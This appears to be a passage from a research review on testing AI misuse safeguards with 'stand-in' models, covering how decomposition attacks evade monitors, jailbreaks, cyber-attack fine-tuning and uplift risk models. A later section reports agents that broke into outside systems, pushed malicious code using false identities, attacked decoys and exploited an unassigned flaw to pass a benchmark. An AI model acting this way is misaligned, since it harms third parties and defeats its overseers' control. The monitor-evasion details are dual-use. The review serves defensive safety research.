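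Sun and colleagues then tested practical monitors, which were allowed to block at most 1 percent of the matching honest requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. The best monitor within both limits let 97.6 percent of attacks succeed at the first attempt. An adaptation of the cross-account monitor blocked nothing at the threshold chosen for it. On unfamiliar kinds of task, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded at the first attempt against every monitor that stayed within the limits, and every attack succeeded with one retry. A hypothetical monitor given information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking any honest requests.

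These results are consistent with the earlier success of cross-account monitoring, because the harmless traffic was different. Ordinary coding and web conversations are easier to tell from attacks than harmless requests for the same pieces an attacker needs. How often honest users ask for such pieces is unknown, and in biology it probably varies by subject. If a task depends on one obscure piece that few researchers need, *D* is small and blocking that piece affects few honest users. Blocking common laboratory methods would affect many more.

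The study also found a flaw in its data that could affect a stand-in test. A simple word-based classifier separated attack requests from matching honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999, because all the honest ones began with the same phrase. Without that phrase, the AUC fell to 0.49. If researchers use different models or instructions to produce the harmful and harmless requests in a test, the monitor may learn to tell them apart by how they were made.

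Linking accounts better would help more than interpreting requests better. Sun and colleagues suggest using payment records, reputation, rate limits and privacy-preserving credentials, although these make a service harder to use. The 2025 benchmark paper also proposes making disposable accounts harder to obtain, perhaps with identity checks like those banks use. A stand-in can't show whether such measures work, because they depend on what the developer knows about its customers rather than on what the model knows.

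### How knowledge changes the evidence

A more knowledgeable model can give a fuller answer to the same harmless-looking request, so an attacker may need fewer requests and the monitor gets fewer chances to flag one. Suppose a monitor has an independent 10 percent chance of flagging each of the attacker's requests. If a task takes 12 requests, the monitor has a 72 percent chance of flagging at least one. If a successor model's fuller answers reduce the task to four requests, that chance falls to 34 percent. To restore it to 72 percent, the monitor would have to flag each request 27 percent of the time, probably with more false alarms.

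A monitor that waits for evidence to accumulate can also act too late. If it reviews a group only after five moderately suspicious items, a task that takes four requests can finish first. The developer could lower the threshold, but the monitor would then review more requests from honest users.

An attacker who asks fewer, broader questions may also be easier to catch, because each question may be closer to the original task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that when the weak model divided a question into more pieces, the pieces looked more harmless. The danger is greater if the successor adds related facts to its answers to the same narrow requests, because each request then looks as harmless as before.

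The buffer keeps only a user's requests, so a monitor that reads it can't detect that the answers have become more useful. *Magnet* (2026) argues that defenders should judge what a user has gradually enabled the system to produce, separately from what the user seems to intend. With a monitor that does this, fuller answers could add to the evidence instead of reducing it. The monitor would still have to connect the attacker's accounts and avoid penalising researchers who accumulate the same knowledge for good reasons.

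The attacker's own, weaker model will improve too. It will then need the strong model's help with fewer parts of a task, so the strong model's uplift and the number of suspicious requests may fall together. A monitor may then catch fewer attackers but also miss less harm. Experimenters should therefore report both uplift and detection, and repeat the test with more than one weak model.

Putting a stand-in into the 2025 benchmark without other changes would not test any of this, because the weak model writes all its requests before it receives any answers. The monitor would therefore read the same text whether the strong model was a stand-in or the original. As in any test of follow-up requests, the simulated attacker has to respond to the answers, and in this test it should also stop when it has enough information. The experimenter can then fix the monitor's thresholds and compare how many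 requests the attacker needs with each model and how many tasks it completes before the first flag.

The kind of knowledge added to the stand-in also matters. Because the pieces look harmless, most concern ordinary science, and a stand-in fine-tuned on a narrow set of hazardous texts may answer them no better than the original model. Fine-tuning on a broad range of ordinary biology would be more relevant. It might be simpler to run the same attacker and monitor against two successive released models, which differ in general competence, as a future model would from the current one. Their refusals would differ too, so the experimenter would have to count refused pieces separately. Otherwise, more refusals from the newer model could make the attacker seem to need more requests, even if that model's answers were fuller.

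## What changes when the hazard is cyber attack?

Most of the stand-ins described so far get their added hazard from text, either learned in training or read in retrieved documents. Text matters less in cyber attack, where a model has to run tools, interpret the results and recover from mistakes, sometimes for hours. It learns to do this largely by practising in test environments. Cyber attack also differs from biology because a computer can check whether an attack worked, and because attackers and defenders often make the same requests.

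### Training gpt-oss to attack

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, and trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The set contained high-school and college exercises from public competitions, along with some of no stated difficulty. The model worked in a terminal with security tools installed and could browse the web. Solutions to many of the exercises are online, so the team blocked the sites that carried them, and saw no cheating through the browser.

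The team kept the professional-level exercises for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together.

Training slightly raised the model's score on the professional exercises, but the gain was smaller than the margin of uncertainty, and the score stayed below o3's. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero without hints from the researchers. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in cybersecurity.

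Removing refusals and adding a browser had produced most of the improvement in biology, but neither helped with the cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused them. The fine-tuned version didn't try to browse in 74 percent of its attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4 percent. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints, or guessed or dropped a promising approach too soon, and these problems had little to do with security.

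The team also trained the model on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3, and had it choose among several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Retrying worked, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

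The team may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software and their tools were basic. Still, the study suggests that neither documents nor a modest amount of extra practice will make a current model a good stand-in for its successor on cyber tasks.

### How far models had moved by 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and was the second model to do so. gpt-oss and o3 failed on different ranges, so the results are only loosely comparable, but models are clearly improving at this kind of attack.

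In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the next level. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.)

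OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company has retired its capture-the-flag test because models now score too close to the maximum. The table compares Astra with its predecessor on newer tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench: flaws in software like that used inside OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
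| CyScenarioBench: long, multi-stage attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| SRE-Bench: working out what a program does without its source code, four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

The security company Irregular ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that much of the FrontierCyber gain came on easier challenges, where success rose from 14 to 63 percent. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

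That result is hard to reconcile with the Critical rating. In OpenAI's expert-supervised tests, Astra did break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It took 29 hours to exploit a browser build that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The different set-ups may explain the different results. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet.

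### What a model without its classifiers represents

AISI often tests models with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off, which it is allowed to do as a trusted testing partner. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the purpose is to measure a model's maximum capability. This setup simulates a model whose classifiers someone has bypassed.

Testing a model with its classifier switched off gives an imperfect estimate of what an attacker could gain by defeating its safeguards. The refusal training stays in place, as it did in SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, so the test can understate what an attacker would gain by defeating both the training and the classifier. This made little difference in 2025, when o3 refused 0.7 percent of OpenAI's cyber tasks, but OpenAI has since trained its models to refuse more. The test can also overstate the attacker's gain, because jailbreaks often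 make a model somewhat less capable and switching off a classifier doesn't.

Removing a model's classifiers doesn't make it more skilled, so a model without them is a poor stand-in for a successor. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one Sandbox Bench challenge and Astra solved ten, so even the most permissive test of Sol would have underestimated Astra's skill.

Such a test may better forecast what attackers will soon be able to download. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, the abilities of today's best closed model without its classifiers will be freely available within about half a year.

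Experimenters can also make a current model more capable by letting it work for longer. On The Last Ones, the models that AISI tested completed more steps as their token limit rose to 100 million. A current model with a very high limit might therefore match a later model's success rate without fine-tuning, which can damage its refusals.

But a current model with a large allowance may write more text per successful attack than a successor would, giving a classifier more to read. Astra, for example, solved more of SRE-Bench than Sol while writing about a quarter as much text. Safeguards that catch the current model could therefore still miss the more efficient successor.

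### Letting a computer check the attack

In cybersecurity, testers can have a jailbroken model attack a test system and see whether the attack works, instead of judging its answer against a rubric as they do in biology. Such a rubric may reflect the gaps in a helpful-only model's knowledge.

To rate a jailbreak, OpenAI's testers first check whether it gets forbidden help, then measure how much of the model's ability survives it. They measure this by running the jailbroken model on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known browser flaws. Astra produced no successful exploits on this benchmark when testers used previously reported jailbreaks and systematic variations on them. Searches for new methods did find jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place. Four outside organisations found no jailbreak that met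 OpenAI's criteria.

The same method could compare classifiers around a current model and a more skilled one. The experimenter would run both models on the same attack tasks, using the same jailbreaks, with and without the classifiers:

share of successful attacks stopped = 1 − (successes with classifiers ÷ successes without)

Suppose the current model succeeds on 20 of 100 tasks without classifiers and 2 with them, while a stronger model succeeds on 80 without them and 12 with them. The classifiers stop 90 percent of the current model's successes and 85 percent of the stronger model's, which is only a small drop, but the number of successful attacks rises sixfold, from 2 to 12.

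Automatic checks also have problems. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was assigned, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI thinks this kind of recall may have inflated Astra's perfect score. OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

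A test that counts only finished exploits can make safeguards look stronger than they are. If a classifier stops a model just before the end, the test records the attack as a failure, though a skilled attacker might be able to finish the exploit by hand. ExploitBench is more useful here because it gives credit for intermediate progress.

### Separate access for defenders

A company that wants to fix a flaw often needs to know whether anyone could exploit it, and the surest way to find out is to build an exploit. The company's request to a model and the resulting code can look the same as an attacker's. In those cases, a classifier that blocks the attacker will also block the company, no matter how accurately the classifier analyzes the code.

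OpenAI varies what it allows according to the user. It applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. Organisations and individuals that pass its checks can apply for Daybreak Blue, which permits more defensive work. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security. When Astra launched, only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue.

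OpenAI measured how often its models completed security tasks with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to demonstrate a flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Standard access prevents nearly all of this work, including the legitimate part. Daybreak Blue is still heavily restricted, since Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of the requests in a separate, broader test of advanced cyber tasks.

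Because each tier has its own limits, a test on ordinary accounts doesn't show what someone could do with a stolen Daybreak Blue account. OpenAI includes compromised trusted users in its threat model. A test with a stand-in could measure how much harm someone could do with such an account before monitoring intervened, but not how hard the account would be to steal.

### The missing comparison between models

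No published study appears to have tested one fixed cyber classifier with models of different strength. The comparison in the table above comes closest. Under standard access, the much stronger Astra completed slightly fewer tasks than Sol. That is mildly encouraging, but the safeguards also differed, because Astra had new refusal training and OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model. A controlled test would keep the same text-reading classifier at the same threshold and change only the model.

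OpenAI measured refusals alone on more models. It sent each model a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts with the other safeguards switched off.

| Model | Cyber jailbreak prompts refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

Refusal rates don't consistently rise or fall with capability. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the GPT-6 models, refused more often than GPT-6 Sol. The large increase in refusals between generations is probably due more to the new training than to capability, though the comparison also favours the newer models because OpenAI's attack models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI says some of Luna's high scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse too much.

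### When a test reaches real systems

A cyber agent can do harm during the test itself, whereas a biology stand-in produces text that someone would have to act on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this. That implies the evaluation ran without them, so the set-up that revealed the agents' full ability also left outsiders with less protection.

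OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back its larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, restarting the main one on August 28. It tightened network isolation and now monitors all internal use of Astra with tools, alerting staff who can stop a run. It has since used a version of ExploitGym that keeps the test environment offline throughout.

Later that month, AISI had an incident of its own while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models. The agents had internet access, and the developers' classifiers were off. Across ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

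Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, but most came from one agent's sustained effort, so the counts are weak evidence of which model is more prone to this. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. Faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went beyond their limits when their instructions were correct.

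The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising, given open internet access and disabled classifiers. AISI writes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and failed to revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general network monitoring. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. In October it published an update on its new security measures, which it says are not yet complete.

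Developers can test for this behaviour in advance, but their tests can disagree. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added decoy systems that the model wasn't supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, where other language models generated every tool's responses, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500, so clear instructions helped a great deal but containment is still needed. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour on real systems could differ. Its written reasoning is also less informative than its predecessor's.

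A stand-in with more attack skill and weaker refusals would be more dangerous to run than the original model. Its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in, must withstand the added skill. Astra's ten successes on Sandbox Bench show how quickly software that contained one model can fail against the next, although OpenAI says it doesn't rely on that software alone to contain its models.

OpenAI ran its decoy tests with the safeguards in observation-only mode, where they recorded what they would have done but didn't stop the model. A stand-in test could use this mode to measure attack skill and classifier performance in a single run. Such a run couldn't show how an agent would change its approach after being blocked, and the sandbox would have to contain the model by itself because the classifiers would only observe.

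## How much harm would follow if the safeguards were bypassed?

A test on a stand-in model can measure how many harmful answers get past the safeguards and how long a person needs to get them. To decide whether to release a model, a developer also has to judge how much harm those answers would do. Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model" that uses safeguard test results to estimate harm per year. They apply it to novices, meaning people who work alone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

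### The uplift model

The model assumes that novices fail mainly because they run out of time or patience. It has six inputs:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year
- *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time *t* that people will invest in an attempt
- *p*(*t*), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person invests time *t*
- *Q*, the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded assistant
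- *E*(*r*), the total time a person spends evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered

The success curve *p*(*t*) has three versions: p_none with no assistant, p_pre with a helpful-only assistant and p_post with the safeguarded one. Experts on the threat estimate *a*, *D*, *f*(*t*) and p_none. They use tests of the model's capabilities to estimate p_pre and *Q*, and *E*(*r*) comes from testers who attack the safeguards. For each version of the curve:

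risk per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts, long and short. The uplift is the risk calculated with p_post minus the risk calculated with p_none.

The paper's equation for the risk with no assistant has a misprint, with p_pre where the paper's definitions call for p_none. Anyone who used the equation as printed would subtract the risk posed by an unguarded assistant, so the uplift could never be positive and every safeguarded model would seem to reduce risk.

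### Turning evasion into delay

To find p_post, Clymer and colleagues shift the p_pre curve. A novice with a helpful-only assistant has *r* answers after *r*/*Q* days, and by then has a chance of success of p_pre(*r*/*Q*). With safeguards in place, getting the same *r* answers takes *E*(*r*) longer. If the answers are equally useful, the novice has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later:

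p_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Repeating this for every value of *r* moves each point of the curve to the right and gives the whole of p_post.

*E*(*r*) differs greatly between people, as Anthropic's public challenge showed, so Clymer and colleagues treat it as a random variable instead of a single number. A developer who used only the average evasion time could miss most of the risk if it came from a few unusually quick people.

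In the model, account bans count as extra time. Banning testers during the main evaluation would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic, so the system instead notifies them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures this delay by trying to get new accounts despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. For example, if a ban causes a two-day delay and happens after every ten answers, it adds 0.2 days per answer.

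Clymer and colleagues also account for the developer repairing its safeguards. Their hypothetical developer retrains the safeguards every 24 hours, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could get the whole list of requests answered in an afternoon. In the evaluation, the developer also retrains after every three successful requests, because the paper assumes a novice could use at most three answers a day.

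### The same safeguards around a more knowledgeable model

The developer can estimate the successor's p_pre by giving volunteers a helpful-only stand-in with added knowledge and measuring how their success grows with time. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the stand-in matches the successor. *E*(*r*) still has to come from testers attacking a version with its safeguards in place.

Suppose a task needs 100 answers from today's model, a novice makes two requests a day, and evading the safeguards adds 0.4 days per request. The task takes 50 days without safeguards and 90 with them. If a later model gives fuller answers, so that the novice needs only 40 requests, the task takes 20 days without safeguards and 36 with them. The same safeguards then delay the novice by 16 days instead of 40.

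To turn these delays into risk, suppose that of every 100 people who attempt the task, 40 would continue for 36 days, five for 90 days and two for the 120 days it takes with no assistant. Suppose also that one in ten of those who continue long enough succeeds.

| | Today's model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Requests needed | 100 | 40 |
| Days without safeguards | 50 | 20 |
| Days with safeguards | 90 | 36 |
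| People per 100 who continue long enough | 5 | 40 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 0.5 | 4 |
| Uplift over the 0.2 successes with no assistant | 0.3 | 3.8 |

The safeguards make the task take 1.8 times as long in both cases. But many more people will spend 36 days on an attempt than will spend 90 days, so the uplift is almost 13 times as large for the successor.

The result also depends on how the evasion time builds up. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to find a universal jailbreak and then only 0.1 days per request. With today's model the task still takes 90 days, but with the successor it takes 54, so the safeguards add 34 days instead of 16. Safeguards that are hard to bypass the first time therefore lose less of their effect as models improve, provided attackers can't copy someone else's jailbreak.

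A trial with a stand-in has to record the number of requests as well as the time, because the delay from evading the safeguards depends on how many requests users make. If the successor's users worked faster and finished in 20 days but made the same 100 requests, evasion would still add 40 days.

### Testing the assumptions

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false but think a developer can make each one cautious enough that the uplift model overstates the risk. More knowledgeable AI models make several of the assumptions harder to defend.

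The model assumes nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. In the example above, each request takes 0.9 days including evasion, so an attacker who needed only 15 answers would finish in 13.5 days and wouldn't count as making an attempt. Anthropic made a similar assumption in its 2025 safeguards report, which focuses on attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledged that a person might instead get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help. This becomes more plausible as AI models can put more into one answer.

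The calculation also assumes that the assistant doesn't change the number of attempts per year, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it "likely or probable", with moderate confidence, that AI-assisted planning will raise both the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism and their success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares nine models of cyber attack, seven of which estimate a higher risk when attackers use AI. The increase comes from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage, and none of the four dominates. A developer could allow for this by using different values of *a* and *D* with and without the assistant. If the successor in the example also doubled the number of attempts, there would be eight successes for every 100 attempts that people make today, instead of four.

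The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, because once one person publishes a jailbreak, others need less time to evade the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks, and by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the developer's threshold, longer than the one month the developer allowed itself to respond. The delay occurs partly because attempts take a long time even with help from a model without safeguards. If a later model shortened attempts, the developer would have less time to respond.

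Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) instead divides an attack into stages that must all succeed and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose two stages that depend on information each have a 50 percent chance of success, and a physical stage has a 2 percent chance. The whole attack then has a 0.5 percent chance of success, which perfect information could raise to at most 2 percent. The physical work may also take a minimum amount of time. If it takes at least 40 days regardless of the advice, the successor in the example can't reduce the task to 20 days.

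In the model, attackers also make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. Real attackers would probably rephrase blocked requests, skip some, or use an open-weight model for the easier parts. The evaluation is cautious here because testers may use any wording and start with the easiest requests, a freedom that a real attacker who needs particular answers wouldn't have.

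Lastly, the model assumes that a novice makes a fixed number of requests per day and gains little from making more. Clymer and colleagues advise setting this number, *Q*, at its upper limit to be cautious. This is cautious if the task needs a fixed number of answers, because a higher *Q* means the attacker finishes sooner. But their equation starts from a curve measured in days. If a task takes 50 days without safeguards, raising *Q* from two to three implies that the task needs 150 answers instead of 100. The time added by evasion then rises from 40 days to 60, which makes the safeguards look better. A developer should therefore measure *Q* instead of setting it high.

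### What novices achieve with a model's help

The best public evidence on the difference between p_none and p_pre comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. They had an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions or technical help from staff.

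The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. In the group with models, 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. With only nine successes in total, the results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

Other measures favoured the models. The group using them had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent in growing cells, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The group also grew cells successfully about six days earlier, which is the kind of effect the uplift model relies on. In an unplanned analysis combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

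The participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts per day, far more than the two hazardous requests per day in the example above. But these were prompts of every kind, including follow-up questions, so they don't measure *Q* directly. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows techniques that are hard to describe in words. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, so a more capable model might have helped more there.

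Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Although the models' safety classifiers were off, the participants were beginners at both biology and using models, and newer models are stronger. However, a real attempt would be harder in one respect, because the trial left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The trial had too few successes to detect moderate effects reliably, as the researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent.

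A similar trial with a stand-in would face the same difficulty. If about 6 percent of people succeed with today's model, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A trial that measured progress through intermediate steps would need fewer people. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked in the 2026 trial, the completion rate was higher in the group with models.

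Models help novices much more with computer work than with laboratory work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Despite the safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work. The contrast with the laboratory trial fits the division into stages, since the models helped most with finding and using information. A stand-in that improves people's answers to written questions may therefore change p_pre much less than that improvement suggests.

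### A trial with a known bypass

The shift from p_pre to p_post assumes that an answer obtained by a jailbreak is as useful as one from the helpful-only model. Anthropic tested something close to this in 2025 by asking 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no biology experience, to write a detailed plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. One group of eight could only search the internet, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak an expert had developed. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

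People in the jailbreak group spent almost no time getting past the safeguards, so the uplift model would predict results close to those of the helpful-only group. But they did no better than the people who only had the internet, while the helpful-only group did significantly better than both. The jailbreak group also had three days for the task instead of two, because of early technical problems with the models and the tool. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model much less useful.

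The finding covers one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that it applies to others. With eight people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from the jailbroken model. A written plan is only an early part of an attempt, so the helpful-only group's advantage doesn't show how many more people would succeed in a laboratory.

### How much ability a bypass costs

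Other researchers have measured this loss on more jailbreaks, using harmless questions with known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse biology or mathematics questions, got past the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original model:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

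The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, was measured only on requests that the jailbroken model answered, so that remaining refusals wouldn't count as lost ability. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent. A jailbreak's success at getting an answer didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaking reduced performance about as much in a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as in smaller ones, but Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models lost less performance. Differences in the jailbreaks they used may explain much of the disagreement. Many of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks disguised the request, and weaker models often failed to understand it. In Nikolić and colleagues' study, the largest losses came from methods that rewrote the request, and a stronger model may be no better at recovering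 what the rewriting left out. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

The average loss of accuracy matters less if attackers can choose the best jailbreak. The strongest jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues tested got 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, and reduced the most capable model's accuracy by only 2 percent. They recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

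Jailbreaks may still make models worse at harder tasks. Across all the models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8 percent on the test that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0 percent on the one that needed the least. In preliminary tests on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, the average loss was 40 percent. All the results come from testing one company's models on harmless questions, and most of the jailbreaks don't defeat the company's current classifiers.

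A developer could include the tax in the uplift model by assuming that an attacker makes up for worse answers with more requests. This is crude, because some wrong answers would set an attacker back and others might be impossible to correct. In the example, the 33.1 percent loss that Zhu and colleagues measured in their weakest model would raise the requests needed from today's model from 100 to about 150, and the time from 90 to 135 days, which is longer than the 120 days the task takes with no assistant. A loss of 7.7 percent, as in their strongest model, would raise the successor's 40 requests to about 43, and the time from 36 to 39 days. If the loss does shrink as models improve, a safeguard test on today's model is reassuring partly because of a benefit the successor's developer will no longer have.

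### Can the risk be given a number?

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet confidently quantify the risk of catastrophic harm by this route, because AI's role in helping people build such weapons was uncertain and there were no solid real-world statistics to base an estimate on. The company instead set itself a qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them.

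Anthropic estimated that effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If they were available one day in five, an attacker who needed the successor's help on 20 separate days would take about 100 days to finish the work. The delay would be much shorter if the attacker could ask all 40 questions on one day. The value of fixing jailbreaks quickly therefore also depends on whether an attacker can get all the help they need from a more knowledgeable model at once.

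Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) add that uplift is hard to measure because biological data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and much laboratory skill is hard to put into words. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to fill the gaps with historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that too many cautious assumptions could make a developer raise false alarms.

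A developer can compare a successor's risk with that of today's model without estimating the number of attempts or the damage per success, as long as these are the same for both models. They cancel out when the developer divides the successor's risk by that of today's model. In the example, the successor leads to eight times as many successes whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. The developer still has to estimate how long people will persist and how their chance of success grows with time.

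The uplift also depends on the baseline, which changes as other models improve. Anthropic measured the added harm against the tools that attackers had in 2023. The uplift model compares a world with the new assistant to the same world without it, and both include any open-weight models that attackers can already download. If better open models raised the baseline in the example from 0.2 to 0.4 successes per 100 attempts, the uplift from today's safeguarded model would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, even though 0.5 per 100 attempts would still succeed with its help.

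## What about a stronger model can a stand-in not imitate?

The estimates of harm above treat a successor as a model that gives fuller answers to the same requests. A real successor will also reason, plan and refuse differently, and adding hazardous text to a current model doesn't produce those changes. Tests on the stand-in may therefore make safeguards look stronger than they would be around the successor, which could lead the developer to release a dangerous model, or weaker, which could lead it to add restrictions that needlessly burden honest users.

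### Joining harmless facts

A successor may work out a hazardous fact that nobody gave it by combining harmless ones. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this ability by fine-tuning GPT models on documents that gave distances between known cities and an unnamed one, "City 50337". The models could then identify the city and answer questions about it, although no document named it. GPT-4 was better at this kind of inference than GPT-3.5. Deleting every mention of a hazardous fact from the training data may therefore not stop a model from working it out if enough hints remain.

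Other early results were weaker. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models of that time were poor at combining facts they had learned separately. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then tested whether they could recognise each chatbot from its behaviour. GPT-4o showed some ability to recognise one of them, and GPT-4o mini showed none.

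Those models are now old, and reasoning without written steps has improved quickly since. AISI measured how long a person would need for the mathematics problems that a model solves with a 50% success rate without writing out its reasoning. According to OpenAI, the result was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The result may not carry over to biology, but a more than eightfold rise between two successive models suggests that a stand-in built from the older one could lack much of the newer one's ability.

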